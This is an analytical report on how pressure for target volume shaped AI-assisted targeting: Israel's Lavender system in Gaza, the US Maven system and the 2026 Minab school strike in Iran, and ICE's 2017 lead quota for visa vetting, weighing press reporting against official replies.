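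After a target passed the voice check, permission to strike still depended on an examination of collateral damage, the military's term for expected harm to civilians. One officer said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant in the first weeks, while another said up to 15. Two of the officers said it had previously allowed none for militants of that rank. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against ISIS, said in 2021 that his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

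A fixed allowance also made the work faster. If the expected deaths were below the limit, nobody had to weigh the value of killing a particular man against the lives of the people in his house.

### The Israeli military's reply

The military rejects this account. The Washington Times (2024) reported that, on the day the investigation appeared, the military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who might be one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military's statement to the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and does not list confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.

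The IDF (2024) published a much longer reply that June and last updated it on October 19, 2026. It rejects as "completely false" the claims that Lavender and the Gospel select targets autonomously and that the military uses them in breach of international law. It says a binding procedure requires a trained human analyst to identify every target and an authorized intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander, advised by specialists from other fields, then decides whether to strike. Staff must assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike, never of a whole category. Lavender's data on a person can't be the sole basis for targeting him. The IDF also argues that the tools reduce errors, because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants hidden among civilians, and an analyst who can see all the relevant sources will make fewer mistakes than one who has to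 search for them by hand.

Much of this is compatible with what the officers said. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of a war. B.'s 20-second review was a human check, and a commander may well have approved the strikes that followed. Both sides agree that Lavender's output is not a list of confirmed militants, but the officers complain that the army treated it as one. The IDF also says its tools produce no intelligence that an analyst could not reach without them, which fits B.'s account of getting more names by lowering a threshold.

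On other points, one side must be wrong, at least about the early weeks. The IDF says analysts must examine each target independently, but the officers say they did not have to look at the evidence or ask why Lavender had marked someone. The IDF also rules out deciding by category, while the officers describe one allowance for all junior militants. The April denial is also hard to reconcile with a lecture by Col. Yoav, the head of a military AI center, who described ranking people by their similarity to known militants. He did not name Lavender and may have meant another tool. The IDF's long reply does not address B.'s claims that people demanded more targets and that his unit lowered the threshold.

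The military's best argument against the testimony is that intelligence officers see only part of the process. The IDF notes that the people who identify targets do not decide to strike them, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name might not know about later checks. The argument has some force, but it is weaker for A. and B., who both served in target operation rooms, and weakest for the officer who said he had personally authorized the bombing of hundreds of homes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024) concludes that the military used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy, and that nobody can fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

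*IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected* (Ynetnews, 2025) cites defense sources who said that reviewers had disqualified hundreds of potential targets and that every officer involved could halt or object to a strike. This is evidence that review could stop attacks during that year's offensive, but the sources did not say how many targets reviewers had considered, so the rejection rate is unknown. The reasons they gave were excessive harm to civilians and the possible presence of hostages. Neither reason involves doubt about the target's identity, and the officers who described targeting in 2023 say that checks on identity had almost disappeared by then.

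### The investigations of December 2024

According to Country News, an Australian newspaper, The New York Times based its investigation on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped select and vet targets. Abraham had only six sources. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after October 7 but said its methods had consistently followed the law.

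The Times found that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to a Reuters summary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. This matches the higher of the two limits that Abraham reported. The military also removed its daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. Under that limit, one very deadly strike could rule out others that day, so removing it allowed more strikes as well as deadlier ones. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the military also struck targets on less intelligence than in previous wars and used contested methods to estimate the risk to civilians. These findings support the officers' claim that standards of evidence fell, but they don't confirm that anyone lowered Lavender's threshold to meet a demand for names.

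Two people familiar with the intelligence work told The Washington Post that AI let the military keep up a relentless pace of airstrikes after its target bank began to run low, Ynetnews reported. The Post's investigation also described a debate among senior officers over the quality of intelligence from AI and whether the systems' recommendations had received enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post. Concern about weak review therefore extended beyond the few anonymous officers who spoke to journalists.

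### The database of dead fighters

In 2025, reporters obtained figures from a classified database in which Israeli military intelligence records the militants it believes it has killed. It listed 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. By May 2025, the military considered 7,330 of them certainly dead and another 1,570 probably dead. Gaza's Health Ministry then put total deaths at 53,000:

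share of the dead not listed as militants = 1 − 8,900 / 53,000 ≈ 83%

The 83% is an estimate based on two uncertain numbers. Intelligence sources said the database omits militants whom nobody could identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. The ministry's total probably leaves out many deaths too. The army did not dispute the findings in its first reply. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said the figures were incorrect but did not provide others.

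The 83% civilian share does not measure Lavender's accuracy. It covers deaths from every kind of attack over 19 months, including ground combat, and most people killed in a strike on a home were never on any list. An army that identified every target correctly but killed five bystanders with each one would also produce a share of 83%.

The reporting is better evidence of how the military measured success. Soon after October 7, Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, began sending subordinates a daily graph of militants killed, called the "war dashboard", which he presented as a measure of the army's success. One source compared following the dashboard to watching the score at a football game. Sariel also wrote the book on target machines, in which he complained that human staff "cannot produce enough targets per day". A senior officer in the intelligence corps that ran Lavender therefore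 supported pressure for higher numbers, but nobody has testified that the dashboard led anyone to lower a threshold.

Some units appear to have inflated their counts. An older database at the army's Southern Command put the number of dead militants at about 17,000 but had no list of names, and an official security source said such figures came largely from officers' own reports. An intelligence source who accompanied troops said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". A battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed. Itzhak Brik, a retired general who used to handle soldiers' complaints, said the army treated more killing as more success, "and as a result they lied".

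Officers may also have exaggerated the number of militants killed to make the war look more discriminating. Members of a parliamentary committee concluded in 2024 that the army had done so to produce a ratio of two civilians killed for each militant. Officers with this motive may feel no pressure to kill more people. Whatever the motive, the errors occurred in reports written after the killing, so they are weak evidence of how staff had selected targets beforehand. Military intelligence also did much to correct the errors. Its database requires a specific piece of intelligence for each person it lists as certainly dead.

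### New testimony in 2026

The documentary *NAZA*, released in September 2026, greatly increased the number of witnesses. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, and it uses testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel along with earlier reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) present their film as proof that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. Abraham also conducted the 2024 investigation, so the film is not fully independent of it, and some of the witnesses may be the same people.

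Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, objects that the film presents a system for limiting casualties as a plan for mass killing, and doubts that the film's witnesses knew first-hand about the decisions they describe. The first objection has some merit, since an army that sets a maximum number of civilian deaths is at least counting them. But a limit protects civilians only if it is low enough to stop strikes, and a limit of 20 deaths per junior militant would have stopped few strikes on family homes.

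Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, attributes the demand for targets to the government's aims. In this account, leaders sought destruction on a scale that the army's procedures could not support, and AI made it possible by turning intelligence into thousands of targets that officers could approve one by one. Ben Daniel cites Netanyahu's reported demand for 5,000 targets, and gives the 1,500 in that story as the total for the first 48 hours, which is more plausible than 1,500 a day. If Ben Daniel is right, the people B. heard shouting were passing on a political demand, and better rules for judging analysts would have changed little. The claim that only AI made this scale possible is the argument's weak point. The military had a target bank of several thousand, troops called in their own strikes, and nobody has published what share of the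 15,000 targets struck by November 10, 2023, came from Lavender.

### Volume pressure and the rules on civilian deaths

Volume pressure can raise the number of strikes and the share of them aimed at the wrong person. Looser rules on civilian deaths raise the number of other people who die in each strike. If every strike kills the person it is aimed at, then:

civilian deaths = strikes × (share of targets wrongly identified + other civilians killed per strike)

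The numbers below are invented.

| Policy | Strikes | Wrongly identified | Other civilians killed per strike | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, strict civilian limit | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 1,100 |
| Lower threshold only | 2,000 | 30% | 1 | 2,600 |
| Looser civilian limit only | 1,000 | 10% | 8 | 8,100 |
| Both | 2,000 | 30% | 8 | 16,600 |

In this example, the looser limit alone adds 7,000 deaths, while the lower threshold alone adds 1,500. Together they add 15,500, more than the sum of the two, because the extra strikes are also deadlier. There is no single correct way to divide the additional deaths between them. Mistaken identity still matters a great deal, since the 600 strikes in the last row kill 5,400 people without hitting any militants.

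The real figures for Gaza are unknown, but the evidence for the looser limit is stronger. The military admits that its rules changed, and the Times and Abraham report similar numbers from largely separate interviews. The Times also used records from the conflict monitor Airwars, which include 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, or at least 2,040 in total, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. The choice of weapon also made strikes deadlier. Three officers Abraham interviewed said that the army attacked junior militants only with unguided bombs, which usually brought down the whole house, because it did not want to use expensive bombs on them.

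The timing also limits how much Lavender and the demand for names can explain. The order giving mid-ranking officers more freedom went out on October 7, about two weeks before the army approved automatic use of Lavender's list, so it can't have been a response to that list. Deaths in those two weeks need another explanation, such as the order itself, the bombing of high-rises or the desire for revenge that several officers described.

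The two pressures may have affected each other later. B. said the army cut the allowance for a junior militant from 15 to five after the first week, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" because the unit could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home. Then the army raised the number again. B. doesn't say why, and the reason could have been military need, anger or a shortage of permissible targets.

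## American targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the Minab school strike

Most of the public evidence about American targeting in Iran concerns speed, and none of it resembles B.'s description of superiors in Gaza shouting for more targets. But the US military and its contractors had for years promoted their targeting software by how much work a small staff could do with it. On February 28, 2026, the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. American targeting records still described the building as part of a naval base. Sources told CNN that commanders had gone ahead with strikes despite warnings that such records were badly out of date.

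### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon program to bring AI to the armed forces. Google took part until 2018, withdrawing after employee protests, and the software company Palantir then became the main industry partner. The program's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, puts data from many sources on a single map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in its version in 2024, and the number has since grown, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

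Computer-vision models search drone and satellite video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. A user can select a box, compare nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then order an attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to need eight or nine systems to do this. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it.

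If Cukor is roughly right, the software can save a great deal of time. A commander can use that time to examine each target more closely or to process more targets. The figures officials cite mostly measure the number of targets.

Targeting a fixed site such as a military base starts with a database. An official quoted in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialized analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight. The entry may then go unchecked until someone considers a strike. Planners can generate target lists from the database in Maven, sometimes with the help of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. They can sort the list by criteria such as the distance to a target or the probability of destroying it, neither of which depends on how recently anyone checked the entry.

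The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role for AI, with Claude suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. For planned strikes on fixed sites, "suggesting" probably meant choosing and ranking entries that human analysts had already made. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound was a known, fixed site and had likely been on a list that the United States compiled over decades.

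### Throughput as a selling point

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, set itself a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. This throughput goal is fairly careful because it counts decisions to dismiss a target equally with decisions to choose one, so a staff that rejected 900 of 1,000 candidates would still meet it.

The goal leaves little time for each decision, though. CSIS quotes an assessment that the corps, in its 2023–24 exercises, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the corps used about 20 people. If 20 people had to make all 1,000 decisions themselves, each decision would get:

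20 × 3,600 seconds / 1,000 = 72 seconds

Seventy-two seconds is not long enough to find out what has happened to a building since someone last wrote about it, though a real headquarters might spread the decisions among more people or let software discard the obvious mistakes.

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) reports that the military could handle fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 once language models were added. CSIS describes the same gains as a tenfold increase from computer vision and then a fivefold increase from language models. Its source for the fivefold increase is an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the government, so the 5,000 figure is much less certain than the 1,000. None of these figures measures what share of the targets were correct.

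CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", since people check the labels that the AI puts on images. That argument is reasonable for new detections, but it doesn't cover a building that a person labeled many years ago, because the old label is already in the database and reviewers may see no reason to question it. Matching the 2003 cell's speed in the exercises also shows little about how well a staff would recheck a long list of fixed sites, because that cell dealt with targets that might soon disappear.

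### How fast the military used up its targets

In the first 24 hours of the war, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. That comparison probably gives the software too much credit, because on the first day of a planned war a military strikes targets that analysts have prepared for years, using weapons that commanders have already moved into place.

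The US military had struck 5,500 targets by March 11, the twelfth day of the war, according to The Washington Post (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article by O'Connor (2026), gives a total of 13,000 by the end of the first month. That figure appears in a description of the joint campaign, so it may include some Israeli strikes.

average from the second day to March 11 = (5,500 − 1,000) / 11 ≈ 409 a day

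average over 30 days = 13,000 / 30 ≈ 433 a day

If the 13,000 instead covers 38 days of fighting, the average falls to about 342 a day. By any of these calculations, the military struck well under half as many targets on an average day as on the first day, and less than a tenth of the 5,000 that Maven could supposedly handle.

Aircraft maintenance, missile stocks and the number of sites worth attacking limited the campaign more than the speed of the software did. O'Connor cites an Axios report that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had told the Pentagon and the White House by July that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". The Israeli air force had reached the same point in Gaza in 2014 and 2021. At 5,000 a day, the US military would have gone through all 13,000 targets in less than three days.

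Staff would be most tempted to lower their standards when the target list is short and there is a lot of spare capacity. There is no public evidence that they did so in the summer of 2026. The known failure came on the first day of the war, when the military had plenty of targets.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school's site had originally been part of the base. The naval buildings were a lawful target, as Just Security notes, so the mistake concerned one building on the block, the school.

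In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base formed a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In a letter of July 13, 2026, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), about two dozen Democratic senators summarized press reports that an American intelligence analyst had remarked in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

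The Decoder's account, which relies on Los Angeles Times reporting, gives some reasons why this could happen. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data was 10 or 20 years old. NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, long before Maven existed, also followed a database failure.

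The age of the images can't fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that they were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence had been up for at least three years, and the 2019 analyst had noticed the change. Albergotti's sources said that other analysts failed to recognize subtle changes and missed public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database. A reviewer who saw only the recent pictures, with the label "naval base" beside them, would have had little reason to object.

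Senator Kaine, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on July 24 that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target, a stronger claim than the earlier letter had made (Kaine, 2026). If so, the site passed several reviews in peacetime, when the military didn't need 1,000 targets in a day. Pressure for volume didn't create the error, though it may help explain why nobody caught it in the last days before the war.

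### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN first reported in early July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that their intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to The New Arab's summary, the alerts were part of the platform the military uses to develop targets, and repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. Later that month, CNN's Cohen wrote in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources said commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

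This is the strongest American evidence that a demand for targets weakened a check. If the sources are right, the commanders shortened review and reused old entries, two ways to lengthen a target list without gathering new intelligence. CNN's sources say that senior commanders, who had the authority to do so, waived the warnings themselves. In Gaza, by contrast, B. described a unit that lowered a threshold under pressure from its superiors.

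The sources are anonymous, and it is unclear from their accounts whom the commanders were rushing to satisfy. CENTCOM did not answer The New Arab's request for comment, and a Defense Department official told CNN only that the investigation was continuing.

The commanders may have had a better reason than "expediency" suggests. If most of the old entries on a list of thousands set off the same alert, it would be little help in finding the few that were wrong. Commanders who knew that a naval base had stood in Minab for decades might have treated a warning about the entry's age as routine. Even so, they would have known that they hadn't checked the list.

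Checking the entries with warnings might have been feasible. In an invented example with 3,000 such entries, each taking an analyst one hour, 50 analysts working 12-hour days could finish in five days. Some sites would take much longer than an hour, but the senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so there was probably time to check at least the sites nearest to homes, schools and hospitals.

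Timing is another possible explanation. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, and an opportunity to kill leaders in one place can set the date of an attack, by which everyone else has to be ready. That is a good reason to hurry over the leaders but a weaker one to hurry over a fixed building. CENTCOM could have left the building until the second day or the second week, although boats and weapons at a naval base can be moved once a war begins.

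Another check might not have saved the school, since earlier reviewers missed it. But the evidence was easy to find. Albergotti writes that an internet search might have been enough, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Vetting, a check by intelligence agencies, is optional, but The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

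### The number of people killed

The first missile hit the school at about 11:16 a.m., according to a teacher quoted by Airwars (2026), and the second hit less than a minute later. Staff had just told the children that war had begun and were calling parents to collect them. Boys studied on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, though many reports describe the building as a girls' school.

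| Source | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Democratic senators, July 13 letter | at least 175 | about 120 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 9 | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars, updated October 8 | at least 157 | 123 |

The two lowest totals are the most reliable. The prosecutor announced 156 deaths after identifying bodies, some through DNA tests, and said this replaced an earlier figure of 168. The 156 were 120 students (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars, which records civilian deaths in conflicts, compiled its own list from many sources and identified all 157 people on it by name. The list includes 123 children, all 13 or younger.

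The 182 in the first row probably comes from a mistake about what 168 counted. The prosecutor described 168 as the earlier figure for all the dead, and The Guardian had also quoted state media giving it as the total, but CNN reported it as the number of children and added 14 adults. Smaller disagreements remain. Ali and Stewart (2026), writing for Reuters in March, cite an Iranian ambassador who said the strike killed 150 students, and the senators' total of 175 is higher than either of the detailed lists supports. Those two lists differ only slightly, and by either count this was one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians in decades.

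### The investigation and its unreleased report

CNN's sources said that the U.S. military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States had probably hit the school. By March 11, The New York Times was reporting that a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion. President Trump had at one point blamed Iran for the strike.

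In a third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened. As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked for this assessment. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. One thought leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's third-stage assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. That assessment angered Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. A US official told CNN instead that the Pentagon's internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

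Either way, the commanders still ordering strikes had less information to learn from. Investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, but the sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the results. Between March 11 and the one-month mark, the campaign struck about 7,500 more targets, many of which presumably came from the same database. A general from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April. The official who spoke to CNN said later delays came from the need to look further into failures that went back years.

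In September, several outlets described the findings of this unreleased review, drawing on a Bloomberg report that cited officials involved in it. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Bloomberg*, 2026), the investigation blamed outdated intelligence, late satellite image updates and excessive trust in AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, adds staffing cuts and describes an AI targeting system doing work that used to take human analysts hours. The headline overstates AI's role, since the article presents AI as one cause among several.

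"Excessive trust in AI" could mean that staff assumed anything Maven displayed was current, that they assumed someone had checked each entry before it reached the screen, or that they expected the software to detect a change in the building. Albergotti's sources described a computer-vision tool that compares old and new satellite images, but reviewers normally sent it only the targets that already looked odd to them. Under that practice, a target that looked ordinary would never reach the tool that could have revealed the problem.

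The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, when O'Connor's article appeared. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg had reported in October that Hegseth's advisers told staff to expect no release until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, and that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months. The available information about the review therefore still comes from unnamed officials.

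The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported in September that CENTCOM had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using more AI makes sense if the main problem was old data, because software can compare thousands of entries with new images and public maps much faster than people can. It won't help if commanders can dismiss its warnings as easily as they reportedly dismissed the ones before the war.

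### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

In 2022, the Defense Department began a program to reduce harm to civilians. Its teams worked with commanders on target planning, helped confirm that targets were military, and contributed to "no-strike" lists of places such as schools and religious sites. They also suggested smaller or more precise weapons. Hegseth cut these teams by 90%, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). In a ProPublica investigation, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) describes the whole program as having ended in 2025, months before the war.

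Current and former officials told Allam that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. This is plausible for military operations in general, because the teams' work included mapping where civilians were before an attack. It is less clear whether the policies would have reduced the harm at Minab, because the program existed for about three years while the school was wrongly listed as a military site, and it didn't correct the entry. But most entries get little attention until someone plans a strike, and by the time planners were preparing the lists for Iran, most of the people whose job was to ask about nearby schools had gone.

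The cuts also changed the pressures on commanders. Some staff are rewarded for finding and striking targets, and the civilian-protection teams had been among the few people in the process who could count removing a target as a success. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had also broadened target categories and lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. They were describing national security policy as a whole, so it is unclear from their accounts which rules applied to the Minab strike. These changes would make target lists longer and approval quicker even without a quota.

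### Human error or AI

In a March report for Semafor, Albergotti rejected the idea that AI was to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who gathered intelligence and built the target lists. They argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can compare far more images and records than a person. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

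The facts reported since March mostly support Albergotti's account of how the error began. People labeled the building and failed to connect the 2019 remark to the database. If CNN's sources are right, the software worked as intended when it warned that the intelligence was old. All of this is consistent with Palantir's denial. But software that works as designed can still make an old mistake more damaging by letting staff turn a database into a strike plan so quickly that nobody looks at each building.

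The strike might well have happened without Maven. The entry was already in the database, and The New York Times described the Revolutionary Guard's navy as a top target of the American strikes, so planners working from paper lists could also have chosen the compound. A slower system might still have prevented it, because a headquarters that can handle only 100 targets a day has to leave most sites for later, which gives someone more time to check them. It is unknown whether the buildings in Minab would have been among the first 100.

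Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing procedures. He thought whether anyone checked the answer afterward mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. Albergotti also worried that human reviewers would fall behind the software or give in to pressure to approve targets without enough time to look for civilians.

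### Speed without a quota

American leaders had made speed a goal before the war. In January 2026, Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy, and in March Cooper praised AI tools for helping leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the military uses its targeting systems mainly to produce as many potential high-value targets as possible. He said leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

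Feldstein's claim has some support as a judgment on the war, since destroying more targets had not settled the conflict. The United States had struck 13,000 targets by the spring and had mostly exhausted its list by July, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few ships were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. The claim is weaker as evidence about what happened inside CENTCOM. Feldstein was commenting from outside, and leaders can overrate the effect of bombing without telling analysts to find more targets.

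No published account shows a numerical quota for targets in the Iran war. The 1,000 decisions an hour was a goal from exercises, the 1,000 and 5,000 targets a day are what the system can handle, and the 13,000 is a count of what the military struck. The evidence for volume pressure is that CNN's sources described a rush to provide targets and that leaders openly valued speed. The Pentagon's report could add to this evidence, because its investigators interviewed people involved in the strike and had the chance to ask who was in a hurry and why.

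## Required numbers of leads and arrests in US immigration enforcement

In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds, detains and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, put a minimum number of leads in writing, much as the Phoenix Program in Vietnam had used written monthly quotas. No published account describes commanders in Gaza or Iran setting a written minimum. In 2025, a senior White House aide publicly named a goal of 3,000 arrests a day, and government lawyers then told a court that ICE had no such target.

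### The minimum of 10,000 leads

In the summer of 2017, ICE invited technology companies to help it plan its Extreme Vetting Initiative. The work was for its Counterterrorism and Criminal Exploitation Unit, which looks for foreign visitors who overstay their visas or violate the conditions. ICE wrote in a description of the tasks that the contractor "shall generate a minimum of 10,000 investigative leads annually". The leads would go to the field offices of Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE branch whose agents follow them up.

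The unit was already close to that number. According to the same document, the unit reviewed more than 1 million leads on possible violators each year and sent about 8,400 cases to the field offices.

share sent to the field before = 8,400 / 1,000,000 = 0.84%

share needed to reach the minimum = 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1%

If a case and a lead are the same thing, the quota required 1,600 more a year, an increase of 19%. With a million records to start from, a contractor could probably have easily found 10,000 people who had really overstayed. Identifying the dangerous ones would have been much harder, but under the clause the contractor got the same credit for a lead whether or not the person was dangerous.

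The quota applied to the work of human analysts as well as software. The contractor had to provide a team of analysts, who were responsible for making each lead "accurate and thorough", and "automated lead review" to decide which leads were worth pursuing. Staff had to close the other leads daily and prevent backlogs.

A document from People For the American Way, an advocacy group, cites the minimum number of leads as confirmation that ICE cared about quantity over quality, because the agency set it without regard to how many leads were appropriate. That is a little unfair, since ICE also gave an instruction about accuracy. But ICE required a specific number of leads without specifying in the task description what share of them could be wrong.

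### What ICE wanted the software to predict

ICE told companies that it wanted a system to search social media and the wider internet and predict which visitors might commit crimes or acts of terrorism. The system also had to assess whether each visitor was a "positively contributing member of society", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018). That phrase echoes the executive order on travel that President Trump had signed in January 2017.

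Developers train this kind of software on examples of people who already have the trait it looks for. Courts keep records of convictions, and a small number of terrorist attacks have been recorded, but no agency has a list of people who contribute positively to society. A developer could use income or employment as a substitute, but the system would then give lower scores to students and retired people. By choosing the substitute, the developer would be deciding what the government meant by a good immigrant.

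ICE's *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 18, 2017* (2017) contains its replies to companies that asked for definitions. "Large volumes" of visa applications meant more than 1.5 million records a year. "High speed" meant results in "the most efficient and expedient time frame". When a company asked what "value-added information" the agency needed for its investigations and court cases, ICE answered that it was seeking recommendations from industry. ICE could say how many records would go in and how many leads should come out, but it had not worked out what would make a lead good. Without that standard, nobody could later have counted the false positives, and the number of leads would have been the easiest part of the contract to check.

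Despite the vagueness, IBM, Booz Allen Hamilton, LexisNexis, SAS and Deloitte were on the sign-in sheets for ICE's event (The Intercept, 2017).

### The experts' letter

On November 16, 2017, 54 computer scientists, engineers, mathematicians and other experts asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, to abandon the plan. The Intercept (2017) reported that two legal scholars, Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University and Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, organized the request. The experts argued that no computational method could reliably assess traits that nobody had defined. They also argued that terrorist acts are so rare that even the most accurate model possible would produce very many false positives. Most of the names on the loosest list in the earlier invented example were wrong for the same reason.

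A quota makes this problem worse. Suppose that 100 of the 1.5 million visa records in a year belong to people planning serious violence (an invented number), and that the software finds every one of them. The contractor still has to deliver 10,000 leads:

smallest possible share of wrong leads = (10,000 − 100) / 10,000 = 99%

Without the quota, perfect software could stop at 100 names. The calculation assumes that a lead is correct only if the person is violent. If any visa violation counts, all 10,000 leads could be correct. The experts' objection was therefore very strong against the predictions ICE said it wanted, but much weaker against the same contract's routine work of finding people who had overstayed their visas.

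On the same day, a coalition of 56 civil rights and other organizations told the department in a letter that the program was ineffective and discriminatory and would threaten freedom of speech (Brennan Center for Justice, 2017).

### What changed in 2018

ICE first renamed the program Visa Lifecycle Vetting. CT Mirror reported that ICE officials later told contractors in a presentation that they still wanted to monitor visa holders through social media. By May 2018 the agency had also dropped machine learning from its request, and Human Rights Watch (2018) wrote that the agency would emphasize human oversight instead. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the program's records, obtained an email in which an ICE official later attributed the change to "significant pushback" from several directions, including Congress.

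The department then hired people through what Sharma (2019), writing for the legal site Lawfare, describes as a labor contract, awarded to General Dynamics in August 2018 and valued at $113 million. EFF's records show an award of $101,155,431.20 to a company that General Dynamics owns. EFF concludes that the only real change appeared to be the name, and the monitoring did continue, including under President Biden. But that conclusion understates what the critics achieved, because a program that used software to rate a person's likely contribution to society would have been very different from one in which analysts read posts.

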